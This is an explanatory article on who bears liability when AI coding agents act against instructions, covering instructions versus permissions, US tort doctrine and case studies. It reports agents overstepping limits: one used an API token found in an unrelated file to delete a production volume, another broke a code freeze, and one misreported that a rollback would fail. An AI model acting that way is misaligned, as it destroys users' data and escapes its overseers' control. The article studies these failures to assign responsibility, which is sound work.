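# Dividing responsibility between AI agent vendors and expert users when an agent acts against instructions

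## The parties, the failure and the legal terms

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or calling other companies' software, as well as producing text. Businesses now connect agents to live systems, including code, customer records, payments and cloud accounts. Sometimes an agent destroys something valuable by taking an action that its user never requested or had expressly forbidden. The company that sold the agent tends to blame the user, who is often a software professional and chose to connect it, while the user blames the product. Judges, arbitrators and insurers then have to decide who bears the loss, mostly using rules much older than the technology.

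Chatbots rarely raise the problem in this form, because a person usually reads the answer and acts on it before any harm occurs. An agent can cause harm directly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) covers 30 widely used agents and includes only products that could change things on a computer, choose their own tools and make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions.

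### How an agent acts

An AI agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that engineers call the harness. The model takes in text and produces text, and it reaches files, networks and databases only through the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the two interact in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a failing test without touching the production database, which serves real customers. The harness combines that request with the vendor's standing instructions, a list of the available tools and any rules the developer keeps on file, then sends it all to the model. The model returns either a finished answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness runs the call, adds the result to the text and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for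 the developer instead of another tool call, and by then, Bolin notes, it may have made hundreds of calls. In long sessions Codex also replaces the accumulated text with a shorter version, so a sentence typed at the start may later reach the model only in condensed form.

An autonomous failure occurs when an agent chooses a step that the user had not requested or had forbidden, and the step causes harm. Nobody at the vendor or the user's company picked that step. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, uses "autonomy" in this modest sense, meaning that developers and deployers do not entirely determine the system's behaviour in advance.

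### Why an instruction does not block an action

An instruction is what somebody told the agent to do or not do. A permission is what the agent can technically do with the tools and credentials (passwords, keys, access tokens) it can reach. The difference is like that between a note on a medicine cabinet and a lock on its door.

An instruction is added to the model's input as more text. Developers train models to follow instructions, so forbidding an action makes it less likely, but the model's output also depends on everything else in the input, and the instruction does not add a check on the next tool call. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells users of its coding agent Claude Code that the rules files they write are "context, not enforced configuration".

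Permissions operate outside the model. In Claude Code, a user can deny particular commands, allow them, or require the harness to ask first. The harness checks each requested command against the deny rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches. The model cannot override the result. Anthropic acknowledges that this method is limited because it matches text. A rule against commands beginning with `git push`, which sends code to a shared server, misses the same operation written as `git -C . push`. For a boundary that does not depend on wording, Anthropic directs users to a sandbox, a closed-off environment that restricts which files and networks a command can reach.

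Withholding a credential is an even stronger safeguard. If the agent's database account can read records but not delete them, and the agent can't access any other credential, the database will reject a delete command whatever led the model to issue it. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology regulator, therefore recommends removing the agent's access to a dangerous tool over telling the agent in a prompt to avoid it. The framework allows less strict safeguards when a fixed rule can't define the danger, as with harmful content, which takes many forms.

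In a dispute, the user can cite a written prohibition as good evidence that they did not want the action, and the vendor can cite a broad permission as good evidence that the user could have prevented it. But users do not always choose their permissions knowingly, since vendors set defaults and hosts decide which kinds of access token to offer. Protection can also be narrower than it looks. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox covers only the built-in tool for running commands, and tools that the user adds from other suppliers must have their own guardrails.

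### The parties and what each controls

| Party | Role | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the model on which the agent runs | How reliably the model follows instructions |
| Agent vendor | Sells the agent to the user; builds the model or licenses it | The harness: tools, default permissions, approval prompts, warnings |
| Infrastructure provider | Runs the systems on which the agent acts, such as a cloud host | How far each access token reaches; whether a deletion takes effect at once |
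| User | Sets the agent to work | The task, the instructions, the credentials, the supervision |
| Third party | Suffers harm without having sold or used the agent, such as the user's customer | Usually nothing |

One company can fill several of these roles. Anthropic is both model developer and agent vendor for Claude Code. More often, different companies fill them. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied run on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini. When an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, on 24 April 2026, the vendor was the maker of Cursor, the model developer was Anthropic and the host was Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

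People new to these disputes tend to overlook the hosting company. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the blog of the host Railway, Abdelwahab writes that deletions made through Railway's API used to take effect immediately, while users had 48 hours to undo the same deletion made on its website. Railway has since added the delay to the API, a change that neither the agent vendor nor the model developer could have made.

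The EU's AI Act uses slightly different names. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the Act divides duties among model providers, system providers and deployers, which correspond roughly to the model developer, the agent vendor and a business user. The paper also gives a reason not to place every duty on the model developer, who cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone uses the model in a specific agent, with specific tools and in a specific setting. Some risks still need to be fixed in the model, because otherwise every downstream vendor would have to build the same safeguard.

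*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a chain of actors, none of whom has a complete picture of the system or controls it from end to end. The AI Agent Index website adds that this spread of control makes it less clear who is accountable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats an AI system as a stack of layers and argues that liability for a failure in one layer can go to whoever controls that layer. On this view, a record naming the customer as owner of the finished system does not by itself make the customer responsible for layers the customer cannot control.

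That is a sensible starting point, but it seldom singles out one party, because several parties could usually have prevented the loss. If an agent deletes a database, for example, a better-trained model might not have requested the deletion, the harness could have asked for approval, the host could have delayed the deletion, and the user could have supplied a credential with fewer permissions.

### The legal terms, with a pressure cooker

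A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can order compensation. Under US tort law, an injured person can sue the seller of a product in two main ways. Suppose a cook opens a pressure cooker and the steam still inside burns her.

A party is negligent if it owes someone a duty of care and harms them by failing to take reasonable care. To prove negligence, the cook would have to show that the manufacturer behaved unreasonably, for example by skipping a test of the lid that any competent manufacturer would have run. Users can be negligent too. A company that connects an agent to its customers' records without precautions may have to compensate those customers for any resulting harm.

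Strict product liability shifts attention from the maker's conduct to the product. The cook need not prove carelessness. She must prove that the cooker was defective when it left the seller's hands and that the defect caused her burns. US courts recognise three kinds of defect:

- **Manufacturing defect:** the individual item departs from its own plan. Her cooker left the factory with a cracked latch, and the others on the line did not.
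- **Design defect:** the plan itself is unreasonably dangerous. Every cooker came out as intended, but the lid turns while there is pressure inside, and a cheap interlock would have held it shut.
- **Warning defect:** the seller left out a warning or instruction that users needed. The booklet never mentions that pressure stays in the pot after the heat is off.

In strict liability claims over a product's design or warnings, many US courts ask whether a safer design or a fuller warning would have been reasonable, which makes the test close to negligence.

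Agents fit these categories imperfectly. Copies of a program are normally identical, so the cracked latch has no obvious counterpart. Herbosch concedes that the line between manufacturing and design defects does not fit AI neatly, and proposes counting inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, but holds that tort law needs adjustment rather than replacement. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would rely mainly on negligence for the developers of large general-purpose models, with two changes. The first would widen the developer's duty of care to cover economic or emotional injury when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. The second would send a claim to a jury without further proof of what the developer did wrong if the model's behaviour clearly contravenes legitimate expectations of safe performance. An agent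 that deletes a database it was told to leave alone might fall under that second rule, though the rule is a proposal for negligence law and not a description of what courts already do. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to the makers of defective software and components.

Whichever route the cook takes, she must prove causation. If she claims the cooker should have had an interlock, she must show that one would have prevented the burn. If the steam came from a safety valve on the side, not from under the lid, an interlock would have made no difference, and the claim fails even if the design was bad. For an agent, the equivalent test is whether the omitted safeguard would have stopped this particular action. Courts also ask whether the harm was of a kind that the danger made foreseeable.

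Comparative fault divides responsibility by percentage, and some of it can be assigned to the injured person. Suppose the cook heard the pot hissing and forced the lid with a spoon handle. A jury might put 30 percent of the fault on her and 70 percent on the manufacturer, and she would then collect $70,000 of $100,000 in damages. In many states she would collect nothing if her share of the fault passed a threshold of about half.

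### Two positions on who should pay

An AI agent cannot be a defendant. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes that agents cannot pay damages or appear in court, and expects US judges to look instead to the people and companies behind them. A Canadian tribunal has rejected an airline's argument that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity. A California statute, AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute still allows a vendor and a user to blame each other.

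Under the blame-the-user position, whoever gave the agent access and chose to rely on it should bear the loss. Users know what their systems contain, decide which credentials the agent can reach and can keep backups, none of which a vendor selling to thousands of businesses can do for them. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes close to this view. It gives the end user final responsibility for choosing to use the chain of services, but it also makes the agent responsible for protecting that user from harm.

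Under the blame-the-design position, a product is defective if it can take a forbidden, irreversible action unchecked, no matter who is using it. The vendor can learn from failures across all its customers and protect them with one approval step, while even an expert user has to foresee alone each way the agent could cause a disaster. Frankfurt Kurnit expects plaintiffs to argue similarly, citing weak guardrails or the lack of human approval for high-stakes actions.

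### The order of the questions

Neither position decides a case by itself. A decision-maker has to work through narrower questions, and their order matters because an early answer can make a later question unnecessary. For example, a contract between the vendor and the user may already assign the loss to one of them.

1. What did the user tell the agent, what could the agent reach, and what did it do?
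2. Who suffered the loss, and does product liability cover a loss of that kind?
3. What do the contract and any insurance policies already settle?
4. Did the vendor warn adequately of the danger?
5. If it did not, does the user's expertise excuse the missing warning?
6. Was the agent's design defective, whatever the vendor said about it?
7. How do the fault and the money divide among the parties who remain?

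## Establishing what the agent was told, what it could reach and what it did

Nearly every later question depends on details such as which command the agent ran, whose credential it used and what the rules file contained that day. In the best-known public cases, most of these details come from social media posts the affected user wrote soon after the loss, followed by a reply from a company with a product to defend. These accounts are useful but incomplete, and some of the missing details could change who pays for the loss.

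### The records to collect

A good reconstruction is a timeline whose entries rest on records that existed before anyone started arguing.

| What to establish | Best record | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in force | Prompts, rules files with their edit history, the vendor's system prompt for that version | User; agent vendor |
| Credentials within reach | Files the agent could read; the record of each token's creation and scope | User; infrastructure provider |
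| Sequence of actions | Session transcript with every tool call and result; the host's API log | User or agent vendor; infrastructure provider |
| Confirmations | Approval settings, approval requests and the answers to them | User; agent vendor |
| Backups | Schedule, storage location, attempts to restore | User; infrastructure provider |
| Who chose each setting | Configuration history; the defaults on that date | All of them |

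Several of these records are easy to lose. Vendors revise their system prompts, so the relevant version is the one in use when the agent acted. A user can edit a rules file after the accident, so its edit history is better evidence than the file itself. Harnesses such as Codex condense long sessions, so the conversation on the user's screen may contain more than the model received. Anyone who argues that the model disregarded an instruction should first check that the instruction was still in the model's input.

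The strongest entries are those that two parties with opposed interests recorded independently. If the transcript on the user's machine and the host's API log show the same time, command and token, there is little left to dispute about what the agent did.

### PocketOS on 24 April 2026

Car rental businesses use PocketOS's software to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder published the first account of the deletion on X the next day. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the events of that Friday afternoon ran as follows:

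1. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the software that customers do not use.
2. The agent ran into a credential mismatch.
3. It looked for an API token, a key that lets one program give orders to another, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. It used the token to send the host, Railway, a single command to delete a volume, which is a unit of disk storage.
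5. Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database and its backups. Crane puts the time at nine seconds.

Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, confirms the command, the token on the user's machine and the production volume, and agrees that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. So the customer and the host both describe an autonomous failure. The public record has no account from the agent vendor, Cursor, or the model developer, Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), written after Railway had recovered the data, notes that neither company had addressed its part in the accident.

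It is still unclear why the agent, which was working in staging, sent Railway the identifier of a production volume. The two environments may have shared a volume, which would point to how somebody had set up the system, or the agent may have picked the wrong identifier from a list, which would point to the model. Railway's log would contain the identifier but not where the agent got it. The session transcript should contain the earlier result the agent copied it from.

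### What the rules covered

Crane writes that Cursor's safety rules and PocketOS's own project rules both failed, but his post contains only fragments of them. The most specific fragment, which the agent reproduced when Crane questioned it afterwards, prohibits "destructive/irreversible git commands" that the user has not explicitly requested. Git is a program developers use to track versions of their code, and deleting a volume through Railway's API is not a git command, so the rule, read literally, did not forbid what the agent did. In its answer, the agent extended the rule by analogy, calling the deletion far worse than the git operations that the rule names. The other fragment, a profane order never to guess, is too general to prohibit any particular command.

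A vendor's lawyer would press that literal reading, although it also weakens the vendor's position. Crane describes the quoted rules as consistent with both Cursor's documented system prompt and his own project rules. If Cursor's maker wrote the git rule, it had foreseen that the model might take irreversible steps unasked, but had prohibited only one kind. PocketOS can show that nobody requested a deletion, but we would need the full text of the project rules to know whether anybody had expressly forbidden this one.

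### How the agent came to hold the token

Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to PocketOS's decision to give the agent access to production, and some social media users made the same charge. Information Age quotes Crane's reply, "Didn't give it access, it found it".

Railway has given two accounts of how the agent got the token. In one, its chief executive, Jake Cooper, described a "rogue customer AI" that had been granted a token with full permissions (quoted in Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, ABC News). In the other, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found the token stored on the user's machine.

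The two verbs are consistent if one separates instructions from permissions. On Crane's account, nobody at PocketOS handed the agent that token or told it to use it. But the company kept a working token in a file that the agent could read, so the agent could reach Railway's API. Crane concedes that he created the token himself, to add and remove web domains, and that the company stored it without knowing what else it could do. He writes that the company would never have stored it there had it known.

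The founder and the host disagree about whether the token's access could have been narrower. Crane claims that every Railway token is effectively a master key and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, and that PocketOS's token had the broadest scope, covering the whole account. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest way to create one gave it too much access.

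A decision-maker should check what the narrower tokens could do, because the ones Abdelwahab lists are narrower in where they can act. He mentions permissions for particular kinds of operation only for a separate sign-in route, meant for other companies' apps. A token limited to PocketOS's production environment, where its customers' web domains presumably were, might still have been able to delete the production volume. If so, choosing a narrower token would not have prevented this loss, and the criticism that PocketOS chose badly would be much weaker. Railway's permission records for that date could show whether such a token could delete the volume.

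### The confirmations nobody had to give

Railway's API deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. Abdelwahab explains that the API had always carried out any authenticated command, because automated scripts depend on that, and that the agent's request looked like any other. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below* thought such an interface might have been acceptable when its users were people, who rarely do something so destructive through an API without understanding it.

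An approval prompt in Cursor could also have stopped the command. Crane cites Cursor's published advice on human approval for privileged operations, but he doesn't say in his post which approval setting PocketOS was using. If Cursor was set to ask for approval and ran the command anyway, the product didn't work as configured. If somebody at PocketOS had switched approvals off, Cursor's maker has its best argument that PocketOS was responsible. If the command ran without approval because of how the vendor shipped the product, the missing approval counts against the vendor instead. The settings file and the harness's log of approval requests would show which of these happened.

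Crane has since moved closer to his critics' position. In the ABC interview he remained enthusiastic about AI, but told Leib that he did not think people fully understood the risks "because I thought we were protected". This candid remark supports a claim that the companies' assurances misled him, but it also raises the question of what a software founder should have checked.

### The three-month-old backup and the recovery

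Reports on the lost data conflict mainly because they describe different days. On Saturday 25 April, Crane wrote that the newest copy he could recover was three months old and that PocketOS was running on it. His customers had no record of the people arriving to collect cars, so he spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. On Sunday, according to Leib, Crane posted that the data was back. Tom's Hardware reproduces a message from him dated 27 April with the same news and describes the recovery as apparently complete. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that PocketOS worked from the old copy until Railway recovered the data, which took two days.

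So the facts would support a claim for a weekend of disruption, but not one for three permanently lost months of reservations. The thirty minutes often cited for the recovery leaves out most of the two days since the deletion, because Cooper counts from the moment he connected with Crane, and Crane from the moment Cooper found out. Yet Crane's original post says he alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion. The post is inconsistent about what followed, because it quotes a reply from Cooper and later complains that Cooper had not responded publicly. The timestamps on those messages would show how long Railway knew of the problem before acting, which could affect its share of the loss.

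The state of the backups is also less clear than the headlines suggest. Railway's documentation page *Backups* warns under "Caveats" that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups, and Crane accuses the company of burying this warning. But Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups *look* unavailable in Railway's interface, and that the company keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Both accounts may be true of different copies. PocketOS did not know that the off-site copies existed, and the only copy it could restore by itself that day was an old one.

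Railway cannot reverse every deletion. In the forum post *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer using the name docrocket-mad asked the company for the same rescue after a command inside the database had destroyed its contents. An unsigned reply explained that PocketOS's agent had deleted the volume through Railway's own API, and that Railway keeps a snapshot to guard against such deletions, whereas this customer's volume was intact and only the data in it was gone. The customer had no backups, so Railway could not help. Whether lost data is recoverable can depend on the exact command, which is one reason to establish what that command was and not just that "an agent deleted the database".

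### Why the agent's "confession" is weak evidence

Crane later asked the agent why it had made the deletion. The agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, had run a destructive action that nobody requested and had not read Railway's documentation. Crane presents this reply as the agent "on the record", and several news reports quoted it.

An agent's confession is weaker evidence than a person's, because people remember their own reasons and seldom admit fault without cause, and neither can be assumed of an agent. The model answered Crane's question by producing a plausible continuation of the session's text. The harness keeps the words of a session but no separate record of what led the model to each command. The explanation is therefore largely an interpretation of a transcript that a lawyer could read directly. It was also written for an angry customer, and Live Science cites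 earlier findings that AI agents tend to produce what will please the user. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to be skeptical of details that came from the chatbot.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models chose A more often on the new questions, and the reasoning they wrote defended that choice without mentioning the pattern. These models were older than Claude Opus 4.6, and they wrote their reasoning before answering, not afterwards. But if reasoning written at the time can leave out what led to an answer, an account written after a disaster deserves no more trust.

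An agent can also be wrong about plain facts. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a software development platform, deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Lemkin reported that the agent told him a rollback would not work, but it worked when he tried it.

An agent's confession is best used as a list of claims to check. PocketOS's agent quoted a rule, which can be compared with the system prompt. It said nobody had asked for a deletion, which can be checked against the user's prompts. It also said it had not read the documentation, and the transcript will show whether it requested those pages. Its claim that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging is harder to check because it concerns a reason. If the model wrote something to that effect *before* it sent the command, that text is much better evidence than the later confession, though Turpin and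 colleagues showed that even this kind of text can mislead.

US evidence law leads to a similar ranking. The federal hearsay rules define a statement as something a *person* asserts, so an agent's text is hard to treat as an admission by the company that sold it. A party relying on the text would have to persuade the court that it is reliable. One accepted way to authenticate a machine's output is to show that the process behind it produces accurate results. A hosting company can show this for a server log by explaining how the server writes each line, but it would be much harder to show for a model's account of its own reasons.

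Neither negligence nor product liability requires proof of why the agent acted as it did, so its reasons matter less than the attention they get suggests. A court needs to know what the agent did, what the parties had done beforehand and whether an omitted safeguard would have stopped the agent, and logs are good evidence of all three.

### Replit, Kiro and the 48,000 files

Lemkin was trying out Replit's agent when it deleted the database. Fortune (2025) reports that nobody was supposed to change the live system because a code freeze was in force, and that the agent admitted to breaking explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. Those admissions, including a remark that it had "panicked", have the same weakness as the PocketOS confession. The evidence for the freeze does not depend on them, because Lemkin had been documenting the project in public. The freeze was an instruction,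 and no lock on the database enforced it. Replit supplied both the agent and the platform it ran on, so it had no separate host to blame. Its chief executive publicly called the deletion unacceptable.

Amazon took the opposite position on Kiro, its own coding agent. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that Kiro had deleted and rebuilt a live environment the previous December, causing a 13-hour interruption to a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their costs. Amazon replied publicly that the cause was user error, saying that an engineer's role had broader permissions than intended and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. No report mentions an instruction that Kiro broke. Amazon was both vendor and user, so it was blaming its own staff, which protected the product's reputation but did some harm to the engineer's. Its explanation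 is probably accurate about the permissions, but does not address why the agent chose to delete an environment.

In the September 2026 case, a developer working on software for analysing stock options asked Claude Code to repair copies of his files and leave the originals alone, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). Ten of the eleven repairs went well. The last was to rebuild a "mirror", the set of copies used for testing. The existing script could not do that, so the agent wrote a replacement that would first delete the old mirror. The mirror contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The agent's script followed them into the original files and deleted those too.

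The script's log, made at the time, shows how many files were deleted, but the figure for how many should have been kept comes from the developer who lost them. Antipov (2026) reports in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that the log counted 55,550 deleted files. The developer attributes 7,332 of them to the old mirror, which the agent was meant to remove, and the other 48,218 to his live project. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes the original Reddit post as deleted.

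The agent broke an instruction without choosing a forbidden act. Deleting the old mirror was part of the job, and a bug in the program it wrote to do this caused the harm. A human contractor who made the same error would look careless rather than disobedient. Commenters on Reddit mostly blamed the developer, who admitted that he had no current copy of the project in a remote repository. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* summarises the criticism that he should have had one before letting an AI touch working code. This criticism is fair about the size of the loss but weaker as an account of the cause, partly because some protections were unavailable to him. Antipov points out that Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not run on Windows without an additional Linux layer. A rule against particular delete commands might not have helped either,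 because the deletions happened inside a script.

| Incident | Explicit instruction broken? | Permission exceeded? | Whom the parties blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Unclear; nobody requested the deletion, but the quoted rule covers git commands | Not technically; the token could do far more than its purpose required | Crane blamed Cursor and Railway; Railway blamed the customer's agent and token, and conceded flaws in its own design |
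| Replit, July 2025 | Yes, a code freeze | Not technically | Lemkin blamed Replit, whose chief executive accepted the criticism |
| Kiro, December 2025 | None reported | No; the engineer's access was broader than intended | Amazon blamed its engineer's access settings |
| Claude Code, September 2026 | Yes, on the developer's account | No | The developer described an error by the agent; commenters blamed him for having no backup |

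In each of these cases, the system accepted the command because the agent's access allowed it, and no one reports that the agent got past a technical barrier. Such disputes therefore tend to depend on who set the permission, who knew how far it reached and who could have narrowed it.

Four well-publicised accidents cannot show how often agents do this, and the available statistics are not much help. Many come from security companies, which sell the remedy. Information Age cites a survey by one such company, Rubrik, in which 86 percent of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders expected agents to outpace their organisation's guardrails within a year. The survey measured how worried these leaders were, so it cannot be used to estimate the number of accidents. Crane's list of earlier failures by Cursor mixes a bug that a Cursor employee acknowledged with complaints from the company's user forum.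 Even a careful tally of public reports would miss firms that restored a backup and told no one, and would count some stories twice. An insurer setting a premium, or a lawyer trying to prove that a vendor knew of a danger, should ask for the vendor's own incident records, including near misses in which a person refused the command.

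## Identifying who was harmed and whether product liability covers the loss

The deletion of PocketOS's database disrupted business for the company and its car rental customers but injured nobody. A US court could reject a product-liability claim for this kind of harm before considering fault. It might hold that an agent is not a "product", which would rule out strict liability. Or it might hold that the loss is purely financial, which would usually rule out negligence too and leave PocketOS with whatever remedies its contracts provide.

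### Whether an agent is a product

McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*, write that for decades US courts treated software as a service and decided disputes under the user agreement. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an unofficial summary of US law that judges often follow, defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things can qualify if they are distributed and used similarly enough, but services do not.

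Judges have often treated misleading ideas differently from things that work badly. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. The court contrasted the book with an aeronautical chart, which a pilot uses much like a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also be a product.

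Courts have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. In *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), a California court called Facebook more like a service than a product, though it did not decide how to classify the recommendation algorithms. Later that year, a judge in California's coordinated social media litigation held that the platforms were not products but allowed negligence claims to continue. A federal judge hearing similar claims examined the platforms' functions separately and found some close enough to tangible property to support product liability claims.

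The same question arose in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), where a mother alleged that the design of Character.AI, a generative AI app for chatting with simulated characters, caused her son's death. The company argued that its app was a service. A federal judge in Florida held that the app was a product to the extent that her claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. The judge also found that the defendants owed a duty of care, since the complaint alleged that they knew of the danger, could control it and released the app anyway.

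*Garcia* is a ruling on a complaint, so the judge assumed that the mother's allegations were true. The court refused to send the question to an appeals court early, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling. A California court has since grouped lawsuits against OpenAI under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". McWaters and Stubblefield read this as a sign that judges are receptive, though a proceeding's title is weak evidence of that. In March 2026, a jury found social media companies negligent in designing and operating their platforms. That verdict may matter more, because negligence does not require a product.

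The *Garcia* distinction between how software works and the ideas it expresses fits an agent that deletes a database better than it fits a chatbot. A chatbot causes harm through words that somebody reads, so its maker can argue that the claim is really about ideas. A delete command causes harm when a server executes it. If the harness sent that command without asking for approval, the complaint is about how the software works.

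For business tools, it can be unclear whether an agent is a product or a service. The Restatement's reporters suggested borrowing from sales law, where courts tend to treat mass-marketed software as goods and software written for one customer as a service. Under that approach, a coding agent sold in the same form to every subscriber looks like a product, while an agent that a consultancy builds for one bank looks like a service. Many business agents fall in between because the customer adds its own rules, tools and connections to a standard program.

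The claimants also differ from a business user, since none of the rulings above concerned software that a company had bought to run its own operations. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes a typical consumer case, *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, in which parents allege that ChatGPT's defective design and missing warnings led to their son's suicide. One traditional reason for strict liability is that an injured consumer could neither inspect the product nor bargain over its risks. That reason is weaker when a software company chooses a software tool. A business user should therefore expect a harder argument than the mother in *Garcia* faced, even if the agent plainly malfunctioned.

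### Why courts leave financial loss to contract

The economic loss rule is the bigger obstacle for most business users. In the leading case, *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), companies that had chartered four oil supertankers sued the turbine maker for about $8 million in repairs and lost income after the ships' turbines malfunctioned. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claims. It held that when a product in a commercial relationship damages only itself, the maker is not liable in tort under either negligence or strict liability.

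The Court reasoned that a buyer whose product breaks has not received what it paid for, and that warranties exist for that kind of loss. Commercial buyers can demand a stronger warranty, or accept a weaker one for a lower price. Tort liability for every lost profit could also expose a manufacturer to claims from people it had never dealt with, in amounts it could not predict. *East River* applied maritime law, so it does not bind state courts, but most states apply some version of the rule.

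The rule does not apply when a product injures a person or damages property other than the product itself ("other property"). In *Saratoga Fishing v. J.M. Martinac* (1997), a fishing boat caught fire and sank with a skiff, a net and spare parts that its first owner had added. The Supreme Court treated those additions as other property, rejecting the builder's argument that they had become part of the boat.

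That decision helps users of platforms such as Replit, which supplied both the agent and the system it damaged. Replit might argue that a database created on its platform is part of its product. A customer could answer that the records they later added resemble the skiff and the net. PocketOS would have less trouble on this point, because Cursor's maker supplied neither the database nor the storage.

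Some states narrow the exception. In *Neibarger v. Universal Cooperatives* (1992), farmers alleged that a defective milking system had harmed their cows. The cows were separate property from the milking system, but Michigan's Supreme Court still limited the farmers to contract law because buyer and seller would have anticipated the risk to the herd. A vendor could make the same argument about a coding agent, since a business that connects one to its systems can foresee damage to data.

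### Whether deleted data is property

The exception can help a user who has lost data only if the data counts as property. US courts have answered related questions in different ways. In *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), New York's highest court held that a company could be liable for taking a man's electronic records just as if it had taken paper ones. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), a federal appeals court held that an insurance policy for damage to "tangible property" did not cover damage to customers' data and software. Neither case settles whether data is property in product liability law, because the first concerned wrongful taking and the second depended on the word "tangible" in the policy.

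In *Transport Corporation of America v. IBM* (1994), a disk drive in a trucking company's computer system failed, and the company lost data and the use of the system. A federal appeals court applied the economic loss rule and rejected the tort claims, along with the argument that the failure had damaged other property. That precedent favours vendors, but the drive was part of the system the trucking company had bought, whereas an agent is a separate product from anything it destroys in another company's storage.

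A user might also argue that deletion physically alters the disk. This argument is strongest for someone who owns the disk, such as the developer who lost 48,000 files on his own computer. A cloud customer doesn't own the disk, and the host that owns it has lost nothing because the disk still works.

The better argument for treating data as property is practical. If a defective heater burns a customer list in a filing cabinet, the company can recover in tort, and it is hard to see why the same list should lose protection on a server. Vendors can respond that data losses can be enormous, that only the user knows what the data is worth, and that the user can copy it cheaply. Until appellate courts choose between these views, a lawyer should treat a tort claim for deleted business data as uncertain and look at the contract first.

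### Applying the rule to four kinds of loss

The economic loss rule normally bars a business user from recovering lost revenue when the agent has only interrupted its work. If the agent also destroyed other property, the user can claim the revenue it lost as a result. If PocketOS's database counted as property, the company might therefore recover the revenue it lost that weekend as well as the cost of restoring the data.

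A claim for lost data depends on the arguments above and on whether the data was recovered. Railway recovered PocketOS's database, so PocketOS could not claim the database's full value even if a court ruled in its favour.

Some states also let a business sue in tort when the vendor broke a duty that exists independently of the contract. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta Air Lines proceed with claims of gross negligence and computer trespass against CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty update had crashed the airline's computers. That early ruling did not decide whether CrowdStrike was at fault, but it shows that a contract between two large companies does not always bar a tort claim.

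The car rental firms' lack of a contract with Cursor's maker gives them only limited help in recovering their losses. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let a ship's charterer recover for the weeks it could not use the vessel after a dry dock damaged the propeller. California allows some claims when the defendant's work was meant to affect the particular plaintiff, but its Supreme Court declined in 2019 to compensate businesses that had lost income because of a nearby gas leak. The rental firms would usually have to claim against PocketOS, whose contract with them might limit their recovery. Ramakrishnan's proposal to extend the developer's duty to some economic injuries would change this result if courts adopted it.

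The limit on recovering purely financial losses does not apply when someone suffers a bodily injury. Suppose an agent tidying a clinic's records deletes the record of a patient's penicillin allergy, and the patient is injured when a doctor prescribes penicillin. The patient can sue the vendor in negligence, or in strict liability if the agent is a product, and can claim lost wages and medical bills along with the injury. The clinic may also be liable. Herbosch shows how much victims' control can vary by contrasting a driver who chooses an autonomous vehicle with a hospital patient who does not know that AI is involved. The clinic patient chose neither the agent nor its permissions, so most arguments for blaming the user are not reasons to deny the patient compensation.

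### What the EU directive covers

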